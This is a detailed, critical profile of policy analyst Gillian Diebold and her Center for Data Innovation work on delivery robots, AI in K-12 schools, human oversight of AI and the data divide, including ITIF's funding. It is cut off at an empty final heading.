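# Gillian Diebold: career and published work on AI and data policy

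## Education, the Center for Data Innovation and her role there

Gillian Diebold is a researcher on data policy and AI. She worked as a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. There she wrote about AI in schools, data sharing, and the lack of data about some people and places. She has since become a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University. According to her profile at the university's Bellisario College of Communications, she studies how corporate interests shape public understanding of AI.

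ITIF, her former employer, lists Diebold as a former policy analyst in its profile *Gillian Diebold*, but the Center for Data Innovation's author page of the same name still lists her as a policy analyst "focusing on data policy and digital inequalities". ITIF's profile is current. The latest publication it lists for her dates from 2 October 2023, and after leaving she took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute before starting her doctorate.

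Her first degree is a B.A. from the University of Pennsylvania, where she studied communication and political science. Neither ITIF nor the Center says when she joined, how she got the post or what jobs, if any, she held before it. *Gillian Diebold*, an author profile in the trade publication ISE Magazine, lists the same degree and post and nothing earlier. Her bylines show that the Center was publishing her by April 2021, so she wrote there for about two and a half years, possibly longer.

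Diebold's job description mentions "digital inequalities", which usually means the digital divide, the gap between people who have internet access, devices and digital skills and people who do not. Her best-developed idea at the Center is the data divide, a separate gap in how much data organisations collect and use about different people.

### The Center and ITIF

The Center for Data Innovation is the data and AI arm of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit think tank that has researched technology policy and advocated for changes to it since 2006. ITIF describes itself as nonpartisan. According to *About the Center*, the Center's purpose is to design policies "to maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation" in business and government, and its staff work in Washington, London and Brussels.

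Daniel Castro founded the Center and directed it throughout Diebold's time there. He joined ITIF in 2007 and was its vice president while she worked there. He became president on 4 May 2026, succeeding ITIF's founder, Robert Atkinson (ITIF, 2026). His background is more technical than hers. According to his official ITIF biography, *Daniel Castro*, he built training simulations at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, then audited the security of federal computer systems at the Government Accountability Office, which checks agencies' work for Congress.

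Analysts at the Center write reports, commentaries and filings. A report describes a problem at length and ends with recommendations. A commentary is a short, signed opinion piece on the Center's website, often written in response to the news. A filing is a written comment to a government body that has asked for public views. Analysts also organise panels and speak at other people's events.

ITIF lists twelve recent publications for Diebold, dated January to October 2023, and three of them are comments that the Center filed with government bodies. In January, the Center gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy four recommendations on data for the bioeconomy, the part of the economy built on biology and biotechnology. In March, in comments to the European Commission, it praised four points in a draft regulation on population and housing statistics and suggested one improvement.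 In July, it answered a White House request for views on national priorities for AI. Because the Center submits such comments in its own name, they are weaker evidence of what Diebold thought than a commentary with her byline.

In February 2023, Diebold spoke about the use of data at a meeting of senior officials from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. That June, the Center held an event on how AI would affect digital service workers in the Global South. In September, she discussed national data policies on the podcast *Marketplace Tech*.

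### What ITIF stands for and who pays for it

In a statement of first principles, ITIF calls innovation "almost always a force for good" and holds that public policy should nearly always err on the side of encouraging it. It considers faster economic growth the best way to raise incomes, with redistribution a distant second. It thinks businesses of all sizes should compete under relatively few restrictions, but it also supports public money for research and skills, and says governments should help people whose jobs or towns new technology disrupts.

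ITIF holds that policies which put individual self-interest ahead of the broader public interest are almost always harmful, a principle that bears directly on Diebold's field. That principle can easily lead to doubts about strict privacy law, and in particular about data minimization, the rule that an organisation may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. An analyst at the Center could argue about which data to collect and how to protect it, but arguing that companies and governments should collect less would have gone against ITIF's general view.

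ITIF's Center for Data Innovation takes a similar position on AI. In *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, it argues that some worries about AI are legitimate but most do not call for regulation aimed specifically at AI.

Most of ITIF's named donors are businesses with a stake in these questions. ITIF publishes the names of donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, but not the amounts. In 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* had 61 entries, of which five were foundations and one was anonymous. The rest were companies and trade associations, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the AI developer Anthropic, as well as firms outside computing such as Boeing, Pfizer and Walmart.

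Diebold had left long before that fiscal year, but the technology companies already supported ITIF when she worked there. Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks*, from June 2021, found Amazon, Facebook and Google among ITIF's listed supporters. Foundations also paid for some of the work. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* grant record lists $100,000 in general support, awarded in November 2020 for 24 months. For scale, ITIF's revenue in 2015 was about $3.4 million.

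Gizmodo criticised a letter that ITIF and twelve other groups had sent to the House Judiciary Committee opposing two antitrust bills. One bill would have restricted how the largest platforms favour their own products, and the other would have stopped them owning certain businesses that compete with the platforms' users. The letter did not disclose that companies subject to the bills were funding signatories. Gizmodo overstated this by writing that every signatory had such funding, since it then conceded that one of them, Americans for Prosperity, had no outright ties to the companies. ITIF did have such funding. Gizmodo Australia had earlier mocked an ITIF report that charted the tone of technology journalists over thirty years and argued that they had grown too pessimistic.

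The Democratic senator Chris Coons credits ITIF with finding creative ways around partisan gridlock, and the Republican senator Todd Young calls it "invaluable" in developing policy proposals. Both have served as honorary co-chairs of ITIF, so their praise is better evidence of its bipartisan support than of the quality of its research. In 2019, its board included people who handled public policy or government relations for Amazon, Apple, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

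ITIF also publishes a long list of laws and presidential orders that it says followed its advice. The Center's main entry is the OPEN Government Data Act, which President Trump signed in 2019. The act made publishing open data a permanent duty of the federal government. ITIF usually says that a measure "reflected" or "echoed" its proposal. This establishes that ITIF proposed the measure first, but officials may have gotten the idea elsewhere.

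ITIF backed the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill, while acknowledging that many of its own supporters opposed it, which is some evidence that its funding doesn't decide its positions. Companies may well give to ITIF because it already holds the views they want legislators to hold, in which case the donations help it spread its arguments but have little effect on what it argues. Michael Knetter, a former dean of the Wisconsin School of Business, agreed with the figures in an earlier ITIF report on the productivity gains from computers, but advised some caution because of where part of the funding came from. Diebold's reports deserve the same treatment. Her facts should be judged by their sources, but where she worked partly influenced which remedies she considered.

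### Her co-authors

Diebold mostly wrote alone. Her bylines show two co-authors, on one report each. She wrote the 2022 report on AI in schools with Chelsea Han, and *Digital Equity 2.0* (2023) with Castro. *Digital Equity 2.0* returned to the data divide, which she had covered alone in *Closing the Data Divide for a More Equitable U.S. Digital Economy* (2022).

According to ITIF's list of events, Ashley Johnson moderated discussions with Diebold about AI, education and children's privacy in May 2023, and Hodan Omaar, a colleague at the Center, spoke with her at a webinar on uses of AI that July. The list does not name either woman as a co-author.

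### Sidewalk delivery robots, 2021

In her April 2021 commentary, *The Need for Proactive Policies to Support Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, Diebold argued that governments should act early to support these robots. They are wheeled machines that carry meals or parcels along the pavement to a customer's door.

The Center already held that position. Its *State and Local Governments Should Support Responsible Deployment of Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (February 2021) began with the robots' benefits: they make the last stretch of a delivery cheaper and can reduce the congestion caused by double-parked delivery trucks. The Center connected this to its concern about the slow growth of American productivity and wages over the previous decade. It then explained that federal law did not cover robots on public sidewalks, so states and cities were choosing their own requirements, such as insurance.

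Castro made a similar case in the magazine *Government Technology* the same month as Diebold's commentary. According to ITIF's summary of his article (2021), many policymakers had done nothing and some had banned delivery robots. Other cities had limited the robots' weight and speed or required liability insurance. Meanwhile, the pandemic had increased the use of delivery services.

The argument starts with a benefit and then turns to the rule, or missing rule, that stands in its way. Diebold's later work on data and schools often follows the same order. It is an efficient way to write for a busy legislator, but its weakness is that the rule may be protecting somebody. Castro himself raised the danger of delivery robots knocking over blind pedestrians, and described this as the kind of problem that state and local laws address. A speed limit that slows delivery also makes that collision less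 likely, but after reading about the robots' benefits first, it is easy to see the limit only as an obstacle.

Castro gave more space to jobs, which he saw as the source of most of the opposition. He replied that digital switches had replaced telephone operators and cash machines had replaced bank tellers without reducing overall employment. This responds to the fear of mass unemployment, but it does little to address the situation of a courier who loses work in a particular city and has no claim on the better job that appears somewhere else. Under ITIF's own principles, governments should help that courier.

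The Center's complaint about the law has proved more accurate than its hopes for quick reform. A later commentary from the Center, Eli Clemens's *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2026), found that state policy had changed little in five years. Georgia had just passed a bill to raise its speed limit for the robots from four miles an hour to seven. Knoxville, Tennessee, and Jackson, Wyoming, had banned them, and Chicago and San Francisco had pushed back or imposed tight restrictions. According to a study Clemens cited, China and the United States were roughly level in 2018 in both sales and the share of businesses using autonomous delivery, but China was ahead on both by 2024.

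Clemens blames American policy for the gap. Comparing the two countries cannot establish that, because they also differ in other ways, such as population density. Clemens anticipates part of this objection by citing a city in Shanxi, a province that ranks low in China for science and technology. By 2025, robots in the city were delivering an average of 2,500 orders a day at half the cost of manual labour, which makes it harder to attribute China's lead to rich megacities like Beijing. Clemens also acknowledges that too many robots could injure pedestrians and crowd them off the pavement, a risk the Center's 2021 case had not emphasised, and wants pilot schemes so that regulators can learn from actual use.

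Diebold soon moved from robots to data, and on 9 July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published her commentary on *Van Buren v. United States*, which the Supreme Court had decided a month earlier. The case concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Court ruled that people who are entitled to look at information on a computer do not break this law merely by using that information for an improper purpose. Diebold called the Court's reading of the law a win for web scraping, the automatic copying of information from websites. The ruling reduced the risk that researchers and companies that gather public data in bulk would commit a federal crime by breaking a website's terms of use.

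## AI in schools, 2022 to 2023

Diebold started writing about education in the spring of 2022. On 11 March the Center for Data Innovation published her interview with a co-founder of Schoolytics, a company whose software tracks schoolwork. Her report with Chelsea Han, *How AI Can Improve K-12 Education in the United States* (2022), came out six weeks later. (K-12 is the American term for kindergarten through high school.) Diebold and Han argued that software which adapts to each child could narrow the gap between poorer and richer schools, and that the U.S. Department of Education was doing too little to help schools adopt it.

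### What Diebold and Han proposed

They first complain that schools "teach to the middle", planning lessons around the average pupil. Their main remedy is the intelligent tutoring system, a program with three parts. A knowledge base holds the subject matter, a student model estimates what the pupil knows, and a pedagogical model contains the rules for choosing how to teach.

They mention Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that estimates what a pupil knows by updating a probability after every answer. Suppose the system starts with a 50 percent chance that a girl can add fractions. If she can, she will get a question right nine times in ten, and if she can't, she will guess right two times in ten. One right answer raises the probability that she can to about 82 percent, and one wrong answer lowers it to about 11 percent. The system then gives her something harder or more practice.

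Diebold and Han also describe chatbots that answer questions at night, textbooks that adjust their questions to the reader, and text-to-speech software for pupils with dyslexia. They cite a McKinsey estimate that teachers work about 50 hours a week and spend at least 11 of them on preparation, and they suggest that AI could save teachers time by taking over some marking, reminders and messages to parents. It could also use classroom cameras to judge whether pupils are paying attention. Administrators could use it to plan bus routes and cut heating bills. They write that more than half of public high schools already used algorithms to spot pupils at risk of dropping out.

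They name several obstacles. Some families and schools lack devices, fast internet or the skills to use them. Education data is patchy, partly because of the data divide, and many schools have no system for combining their records. Federal money paid for broadband and data systems, but none was specifically for AI.

The remaining obstacle is resistance from parents and teachers, which Diebold and Han mostly treat as a misunderstanding. They blame "unfounded concerns" about the sale of pupils' data for the collapse of InBloom, a $100 million nonprofit project to manage school records. They see "virtually no possibility" of AI replacing teachers. They want the Department to forecast how AI will affect teachers' work, but they also want the same strategy to thoroughly rebut the idea that AI will put teachers out of work. Unions would have little reason to trust that forecast, because the government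 would have chosen its conclusion in advance.

Diebold and Han asked the Department for a 10-year plan covering digital skills, data quality and the public's legitimate concerns. They also wanted grants for AI in schools, with help for poorer districts, and a competition to create a model data-driven school district. They cited the Smart City Challenge, which the Department of Transportation launched in 2016, as a precedent. Finally, they asked for help with purchasing through a shared collection of prices and product reviews, which would spare each of the country's roughly 14,000 school districts from investigating every product alone. They cited an estimate that sharing prices could save schools $3 billion a year.

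### The evidence behind the report

The buying proposal is probably the most useful of these, because the report itself shows how hard it is to find out whether a product works. Diebold and Han write that one-on-one tutoring speeds up learning and that software can ease the shortage of tutors. The research they cite on the benefits of tutoring is about human tutors. They also cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, of how much pupils learn from tutoring systems, but only to support a sentence about the software's history and the subjects it covers.

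Diebold and Han also rely on "learning styles", the idea that each pupil learns best through a particular channel, such as pictures or speech. Many psychologists reject this idea. Pupils do have preferences, but to show that teaching to them helps, experiments would have to find that "visual" learners do better with pictures and "verbal" learners with words, and good experiments have mostly failed to do so. The objection affects only part of their case. They count as personalised learning both a program that draws a girl pictures because a questionnaire labelled her a visual learner and one that gives her more fractions because she keeps getting fractions wrong, and only the first depends on learning styles.

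Many of the report's examples come from vendors. It cites the companies' own websites for Ocelot's chatbot and Merlyn Mind's classroom assistant. The Fort Wayne schools' chatbot scored 9.6 out of 10 for satisfaction, but that score does not measure learning. Diebold also interviewed executives at two of the companies in the report, Schoolytics before publication and Alelo after it. Executives can explain well what a product is for, but interviewing them is a poor way to learn whether it fails.

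Diebold and Han cite a school district in Lansing, Michigan, that was using a chatbot from AllHere to text parents and reduce absenteeism. Los Angeles later hired AllHere to build "Ed", an AI chatbot for its students, under a deal that LA School Report valued at $6 million. The district ended its dealings with the company about three months after unveiling Ed in 2024, having paid $3 million, and AllHere went bankrupt, according to Fortune (2026). In November 2024, federal authorities arrested AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, on fraud charges, Neumeister (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Prosecutors accuse her of defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. She has pleaded not guilty, according to Education Week (2026).

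Diebold and Han could hardly have foreseen the charges in 2022, which concern investors' money and not whether the Lansing chatbot improved school attendance. But Diebold and Han gave no attendance figures for Lansing.

Their evidence for monitoring software is just as weak. They report that a California school district using Lightspeed, which watches activity on school devices, found five instances of potential self-harm in the first week of a school year. They don't give the number of false alarms, which matters a great deal when the danger is rare. If one pupil in a thousand is at serious risk, and the software wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others, there will be about ten false alarms for every real case. Each false alarm can lead an adult to read a child's private messages. In 2025 the NEA, a national teachers' union, asked the Department to prohibit AI that constantly monitors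 pupils or staff without their consent.

Diebold and Han are more candid about software that rates teachers. Many districts use value-added models, which predict pupils' test scores and compare the predictions with the actual scores. In New York, a fourth-grade teacher named Lederman scored 14 out of 20 one year and 1 the next. The model could not account for the drop, and she had no way to appeal. In *Lederman v. King*, a judge called the rating "arbitrary" and "capricious". A 2019 study of teacher ratings in Washington, D.C., found that white teachers consistently scored higher than Black and Hispanic teachers, even within similar schools. The algorithm may not have caused that gap, since it supplied only one part of the rating. Diebold and Han advise schools to check such systems carefully. They also predict, without offering evidence, that value-added models will become more promising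 as algorithms improve.

### ChatGPT and falling test scores

In *Without an AI Strategy, the Department of Education Risks Delaying Opportunity* (1 November 2022), Diebold used new national test results to repeat her call for a federal strategy. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. In her response, *Higher Education Will Have to Adapt to Generative AI* (2023), she treated the panic over chatbots in universities as the usual reaction to a new AI tool and welcomed the changes chatbots would force.

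On 16 February 2023 Diebold spoke about AI in K-12 education at *ChatGPT in the Classroom & Data for Social Good*, a webinar run by a project of InnovateEDU. On 7 March she moderated the Center's event *Will ChatGPT Forever Change Education?* The panellists were Torrey Trust, who teaches learning technology at the University of Massachusetts Amherst; Deepak Sekar, head of the company Prof Jim; Tony Wan of the investment firm Reach Capital; and Jeff Young, managing editor of the news site EdSurge. None was a serving schoolteacher. The invitation described generative AI as "already a reality" to which educators had to adapt. Her session with Ashley Johnson on children's privacy followed in May.

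Her most forceful piece on schools is *Declining Test Scores in the United States Signal the Need for AI* (26 June 2023). Scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, had fallen steeply, and Diebold argued that carrying on as before was at least as harmful as the potential risk from AI. She wrote that pupils who used MATHia, Carnegie Learning's program that adjusts the difficulty of maths lessons, did better in algebra, especially weaker pupils. She also mentioned Khan Academy's trial of a tutor built on GPT-4. She called AI a "no-brainer" where it clearly helps children learn, and asked the Department of Education to pay for more of it in classrooms, particularly in schools with few resources.

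Almost anyone would agree with that last claim, because it assumes the answer to the hard question. Low scores show that pupils need help but not which help works, and MATHia is one product in one subject. Diebold also praised tools that let pupils study in their "preferred modality", which is the learning styles idea again. She exaggerated when she accused the Department of supporting the precautionary principle, which she defined as holding technology back until all its potential risks can be dealt with. The Department had asked for safeguards while endorsing AI's use in schools.

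She also wrote, incorrectly, that eighth-grade maths scores were the lowest in 50 years. The main NAEP test for that grade started only in 1990, according to an article carried by KBEW 98 Country. She may have been thinking of an older NAEP series that tests 13-year-olds. She blamed the pandemic, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Testing Theories of Why* (2025) dates the start of the decline to around 2013 and finds that the bottom half of test takers account for most of it. If the decline began seven years before schools closed, a programme to help pupils catch up on missed lessons won't be enough. The concentration of the decline among lower scorers does support her concern for weaker pupils.

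In Fortune's March 2026 article on school technology, the neuroscientist Horvath goes further, saying that scores were rising and achievement gaps were closing at the turn of the century, so the companies selling adaptive software were solving a problem that did not exist. That is a fair criticism of how the software was first sold, but by 2023 Diebold was considering ten years of declining scores.

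Test scores since then offer little support to either side. *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a ‘Generation-Long Decline’* (2026), from the Center for Education Policy Research at Harvard, describes steady gains in maths since 2022 and a small rise in reading, far short of making up the loss. In September 2026 the international PISA tests showed reading scores falling again in the United States and many other countries, according to Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026). Andreas Schleicher of the OECD, which runs PISA, suspects that less reading for pleasure and more skimming on screens may be part of the reason. The tests cannot establish that or isolate the effect of AI.

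### Human oversight and the Boston buses

In May 2023 the Department published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning*. Its central recommendation was to keep humans in the loop, meaning that people take part in or check an AI system's decisions. The Department wanted AI in schools to be more like an electric bike, which the rider controls while the motor makes the work easier, than a robot vacuum, which works on its own.

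Diebold replied on 19 July with *The Department of Education Shouldn’t Treat Human in the Loop*. She argued that the analogy was mistaken because people do oversee a robot vacuum by deciding where it goes and what kind of cleaning it does. Joining in with the cleaning would defeat the purpose. She thought much of education was similar, especially remedial lessons and homework. If a person had to take part in everything an after-school AI tutor did, she argued, a child with no adult at home to help would have to manage alone.

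The Department gave its own reasons in a short *Handout*. It said that developers can build bias into the patterns an AI system detects and unfairness into the decisions it automates, and that people naturally distrust AI. It thought educators would need systems they could inspect, understand and override, and it rejected the idea of AI replacing teachers.

How much this conflicts with Diebold's view depends on how closely a person must supervise the AI. The handout calls for people in the loop "whenever AI is applied" to notice patterns or automate educational processes, which is broad enough to justify her worry. But Education Week (2023) explained the phrase as letting educators decide when to disregard an AI system's conclusions. Roberto Rodríguez, the assistant secretary responsible for the policy, said that human judgment should be "part of the process of learning", and also warned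 that schools could not opt out of AI, as Klein (2023) reported. A teacher who sets the tutor's exercises and reads the results the next morning would seem to meet that standard, even if the child uses the tutor alone at home. The vacuum owner in Diebold's example supervises in roughly the same way, so the example counts only against a stricter rule than Rodríguez appears to have wanted.

Diebold's own 2022 report contains the best argument for the Department. A model gave Lederman a score of 1, and nobody had the power to correct it.

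Diebold's other example was Boston. By her account, a bus system designed by people gave poorer and minority pupils more of the early start times. An algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then distributed the good start times fairly, but the public objected to the supposedly opaque algorithm and the district scrapped its plans.

She was right about the fairness of the MIT plan. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, gives the figures in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Under the old timetable, white pupils were the only group whose most common start time was between 8 and 9 a.m., the slot families wanted, and only 39 percent of them had it. Under the MIT plan, about 54 percent of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group would have had it.

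Diebold treated two decisions by Boston as one. The city kept the algorithm's routing plan, which eliminated close to 50 bus routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. It abandoned only the new start times, in December 2017. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, by the MIT team, explains that the two problems are connected. One bus can serve several schools if they start at different times, so moving a school's start time changes the cost of transport. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give the district's other, competing goals.

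Parents mainly objected to the new start times. The plan changed start times at 84 percent of schools, and some young children would have begun school at 7:15 a.m. instead of 9:30. Parents said children would lose sleep, childcare bills would rise and families would have to manage several timetables. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. Some of the anger was about the algorithm, and protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms".

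Most of the protesters appear to have been white, in a school system where only about 15 percent of families are. Joi Ito, then at the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed an article supporting the parents, but this made him reconsider. After meeting the MIT team, he decided that the new timetable was better on the whole, as he explains in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. His change of mind supports Diebold's position, but the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a group of civil rights lawyers also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility to rearrange their days. The change can therefore be harder on those households even if they get an equal share of good start times.

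Even if the plan was fair, Boston is weak evidence against human oversight. Arthur Delarue, one of the program's designers, called it a "giant calculator" in K-12 Dive. Officials set its goals and the school committee voted on its timetable, so it was never going to run without people. A political protest stopped the plan, and Boston would have faced that protest whatever the Department recommended about AI. In the half of the project that survived, staff also adjust the computer's routes by hand, and Delarue told Route Fifty in 2019 that their work with drivers, principals and parents "cannot be replaced".

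When San Francisco asked for help, Delarue and his colleague Sébastien Martin changed their method, giving officials a spreadsheet in which they could tick their requirements and see thousands of workable timetables. The district chose new times by April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year, and a later survey suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved, according to UVA Darden. San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked, because a state law required later starts and its schools were teaching online. Still, Martin and two co-authors attributed Boston's failure to people feeling excluded. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), they tested the value of back-and-forth discussion by having AI programs play principals and parents with different wishes. An AI planner found the best timetable for its user in 65 percent of full conversations, compared with 17 percent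 after only one exchange.

In 2023, Louisville's schools used AI to cut bus routes from 730 to 600, and the result was a "transportation disaster". According to a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, AI was probably not to blame, since cutting so many routes was bound to make the remaining ones much longer. The district had set the wrong goal, and a person with the authority to reject it would have been more useful than a better algorithm.

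### AI in schools since 2023

Diebold and Han were wrong to find it "difficult to imagine" schools using AI at scale without concrete federal guidance. Millions of pupils and teachers were using generative AI every day in less than four years, before most policymakers were ready, according to FutureEd's *Digital Trailblazers* (2026). Diebold and Han had assumed that schools would choose and buy AI, so that funding and procurement would set the pace, but pupils could use free chatbots on their phones without either.

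The Department has since moved towards the grants she wanted. In 2025 it proposed making AI in education one of the priorities it can use to favour grant applicants. The American Enterprise Institute describes the final version as thoughtful but vague in its definition of AI literacy. Stanford HAI's *Response to the Department of Education's Request for Information* (2025) had urged the Department to base the policy on proven research.

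Education Week reports that some schools have tried to restrict AI and that Google plans to let schools turn it on or off. Diebold would presumably see turning it off as an example of the precautionary principle. However, a school's caution is not evidence that AI harms learning.

*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*, in Education Week, covers a research review that found some uses of AI more promising than others, with caveats about almost all of them. That is not enough support to call AI in learning a "no-brainer". Much probably depends on how pupils use the tool, which complicates Diebold's idea of an after-school tutor. A child alone at home can ask a chatbot to explain a problem or just to solve it, and an adult who checks on the work is more likely to notice which.

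## The data divide, 2022 to 2023

Diebold and Han had listed the data divide among the obstacles to AI in schools. On 22 August 2022, four months after their report, Diebold published her own report on the data divide. She worried about people and places that companies and governments know too little about, such as a patient with an incomplete medical record or a county with no air monitor. Most public argument about personal data concerns companies and governments that hold too much of it.

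### From data poverty to the data divide

Before Diebold wrote about the data divide, Castro (2014) had defined it in *The Rise of Data Poverty in America* as the social and economic inequalities that gaps in data may cause. Diebold kept his wording. Castro also wrote of "data deserts", areas that lack good data about the people who live there. His remedies were modest, judging by the summary in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Stranded in a Data Desert?* For example, he proposed that the government keep counting people who are hard to reach, and that civic leaders in poor neighbourhoods learn to include data technology in their grant applications.

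Castro connected the idea to a complaint about privacy rules from the start. Lawson (2014), in *Data Poor in a Data-Driven World*, took him to be arguing that worrying about personal data is a sign of privilege, since poor people don't own Fitbits. In an interview with the privacy lawyer Christopher Wolf, in *Empowering Big Data To Empower Groups*, Castro criticised "purpose specification", the principle that an organisation must know how it will use data before collecting it. He said that an organisation that only does what it has always done with data is not innovating. But a company can specify a new purpose as easily as an old one. The principle mainly hinders those who collect data first and look for a use later, though that approach sometimes leads to useful discoveries.

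### The pollen example

Diebold added a scheme for sorting data divides, much more evidence and a longer list of remedies. Her scheme starts from two problems, either of which can affect an individual or a group. Data may be unrepresentative, like a list of voters that omits everyone outside the two main parties. It may also be unavailable for a given purpose, because nobody collected it, nobody kept it, or a legal or technical barrier prevents its use.

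Her example is a city that installs pollen monitors in four of its five neighbourhoods. The monitors measure grass and weed pollen but not tree pollen. An app combines their readings with the allergies in each user's electronic health record and predicts whether that person will have symptoms that day. It can fail in four ways:

| | Unrepresentative data | Unavailable data |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Someone in the fifth neighbourhood gets an inaccurate forecast | Someone whose health record lists no allergies gets no forecast |
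| Group | Planners misjudge how landscaping will affect people with tree pollen allergies | People with tree pollen allergies get no forecast |

The boxes overlap, since the people in the fifth neighbourhood all get the same bad forecast and are surely a group. The example is more useful for thinking about remedies. The city would have to monitor the fifth neighbourhood, measure tree pollen and make sure health records list people's allergies. Only the last step involves personal data. Many of the gaps in Diebold's report are like the ones the first two steps would fill, and privacy law has little to do with them.

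Diebold also sorts data divides by what is missing. A system divide is a gap in the records that a service relies on, as when credit agencies ignore rent payments. Geographic divides affect places, such as rural areas with few sensors, and demographic divides affect groups of people, such as an age group that a survey misses. She puts gaps in public services first and accepts that closing some others, for example by giving everyone a smartwatch, might cost too much.

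### Her evidence

Her education figures show how slowly public data systems develop. Every state and territory except New Mexico had received federal money to build a system that follows pupils from early childhood into work, but as of 2017, only 17 states and Washington, D.C., had a fully linked system.

In health care, 90 percent of nonfederal acute care hospitals used certified electronic records as of January 2022, but only 55 percent used them to exchange patient data. Diebold gives no year for the second figure, and one of her two sources for it dates from 2013, so it may understate how many hospitals were exchanging data by 2022.

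She writes that more than 120 million Americans live in counties where the Environmental Protection Agency does not monitor fine-particle pollution, but again gives no year for the figure. She explains that the law sets minimum monitoring requirements by population, so smaller communities can go without a monitor even if they are near heavy industry. She adds that a 2019 refinery explosion in Philadelphia released 5,000 pounds of toxic hydrofluoric acid without registering as consequential on the federal air quality index. The index does not cover that acid, so more monitors of the usual kind would not have helped.

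Chicago fits her argument less well. The city planned a network of 500 sensor nodes and had 126 by 2020. By Diebold's own account, the richest and poorest tenths of census tracts were both likely to have sensors, while the tracts in between were likely to have none. Yet she presents Chicago as an example of a gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods. In Washington, gunshot detectors covered about a quarter of the city, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Those neighbourhoods have sensors, but the detectors alert the police, and counting them does not show whether residents are better off.

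Diebold's best demographic example is American Indians and Alaska Natives, who make up 1.7 percent of the population. Surveys often reach so few of them that an asterisk replaces their results. Officials distributing billions of dollars for broadband on tribal lands therefore lack a good count of the people who need it. She is less careful about car crashes, citing a 2019 University of Virginia study that found women 73 percent more likely than men to suffer serious injury. She blames crash tests that use male dummies, but the study only compared injuries and did not test that explanation.

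Diebold also makes some slips. She cites a Pew finding, which she dates to April 2022, that 81 percent of Americans thought the risks of data collection by companies outweighed the benefits, but her footnote cites a study from November 2019. She also writes that 31 percent of households earning less than $75,000 own a smartwatch or fitness tracker, but Pew's figure was for households earning $75,000 or more.

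### The nine recommendations

Several of her nine recommendations concern official statistics. She wanted the government to work with grassroots organisations to reach people who don't answer surveys, and to make agencies and charities measure the same things in the same way. Federal agencies used 23 terms for sexual violence, which made it hard to establish how common such violence was. She also wanted to improve private data, partly by having agencies set quality standards for any data they buy.

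Another proposal was to add more crowdsourced and private data to official datasets. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, a map built by volunteers gave the best picture of the damage. But GovExec's *New Report Warns of a Growing 'Data Divide'* cited research on the difficulty of crowdsourcing in rural areas and areas with poor internet access. Diebold writes that rural people generate less of this data, so relying on it could widen one of the gaps she describes.

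For AI, she asked the White House budget office to publish best practices for describing datasets, including their known errors and who is missing from them. She cites an estimate that nearly 30 percent of the labels in GoEmotions, a Google dataset of more than 58,000 Reddit comments, were wrong. Documentation helps developers avoid using data where it will fail, though it doesn't supply the missing data. It is also cheap and requires no further collection of personal data, which makes it one of her best proposals.

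The other recommendations were that federal programmes to close the digital divide should also pay for data-driven services, that agencies should write plans for collecting data in diverse communities, and that the Federal Data Strategy should address the data divide. The final recommendation was for Congress to establish a bipartisan commission to study the causes of the data divide and recommend remedies.

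### *Digital Equity 2.0*

In May 2023, Diebold and Castro presented a choice between holding back data collection and data-driven technology until they are equitable for everyone, and letting them grow while working to widen access. They chose the second because the country had taken that approach to the digital divide. It had not held back the internet until every home could have it, and by 2019, 90 percent of households subscribed to broadband.

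Few people would choose Option A as the paper describes it. The paper says many want to close the data divide by collecting "vastly less data", but its footnote cites a 2015 Pew survey of Americans' views on data collection. Governments can also decide use by use, allowing a pollen app but delaying a medical product until trials have included the people who will take it.

Diebold wrote in her first report that drugs tested on too few women can win approval and then harm women, and that some have left the market for this reason. A woman who takes such a drug may end up worse off than if it had never gone on sale, whereas a family without broadband misses a useful service. Diebold had also explained in 2022 that data is unlike broadband because one person's health records are no use to another. The comparison with the digital divide is therefore weakest for health data, where having good data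 matters most.

Diebold and Castro made 16 recommendations in four groups:

- **Privacy rules.** Congress should pass a national privacy law that overrides state laws, loosen the federal rules on health and education records, and set standards for technologies that let people analyse data without exposing it.
- **More data.** Governments should pay for city sensors, buy more private data and fund datasets for AI. Patients should be able to donate their health records to research.
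- **Access.** People should be able to move their own data between companies, and researchers should get secure access to confidential government data.
- **Quality.** Agencies should agree on definitions, maintain their datasets, improve the representation of groups that surveys miss, and use synthetic data to fill gaps.

Synthetic data is artificial data with the same statistical properties as a real dataset. It can protect privacy, but it is a poor way to fill gaps in a dataset. If a survey missed most of the people on a reservation, synthetic data based on it will miss them too.

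In a single sentence, Diebold and Castro write that eliminating data minimization clauses would help ensure that nobody experiences data poverty, but they do not include this among their 16 recommendations. They also urge Congress to pass a refined version of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan 2022 bill whose first substantive section was a data minimization rule. They do not say whether refining the bill meant removing that section.

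### The case for collecting less

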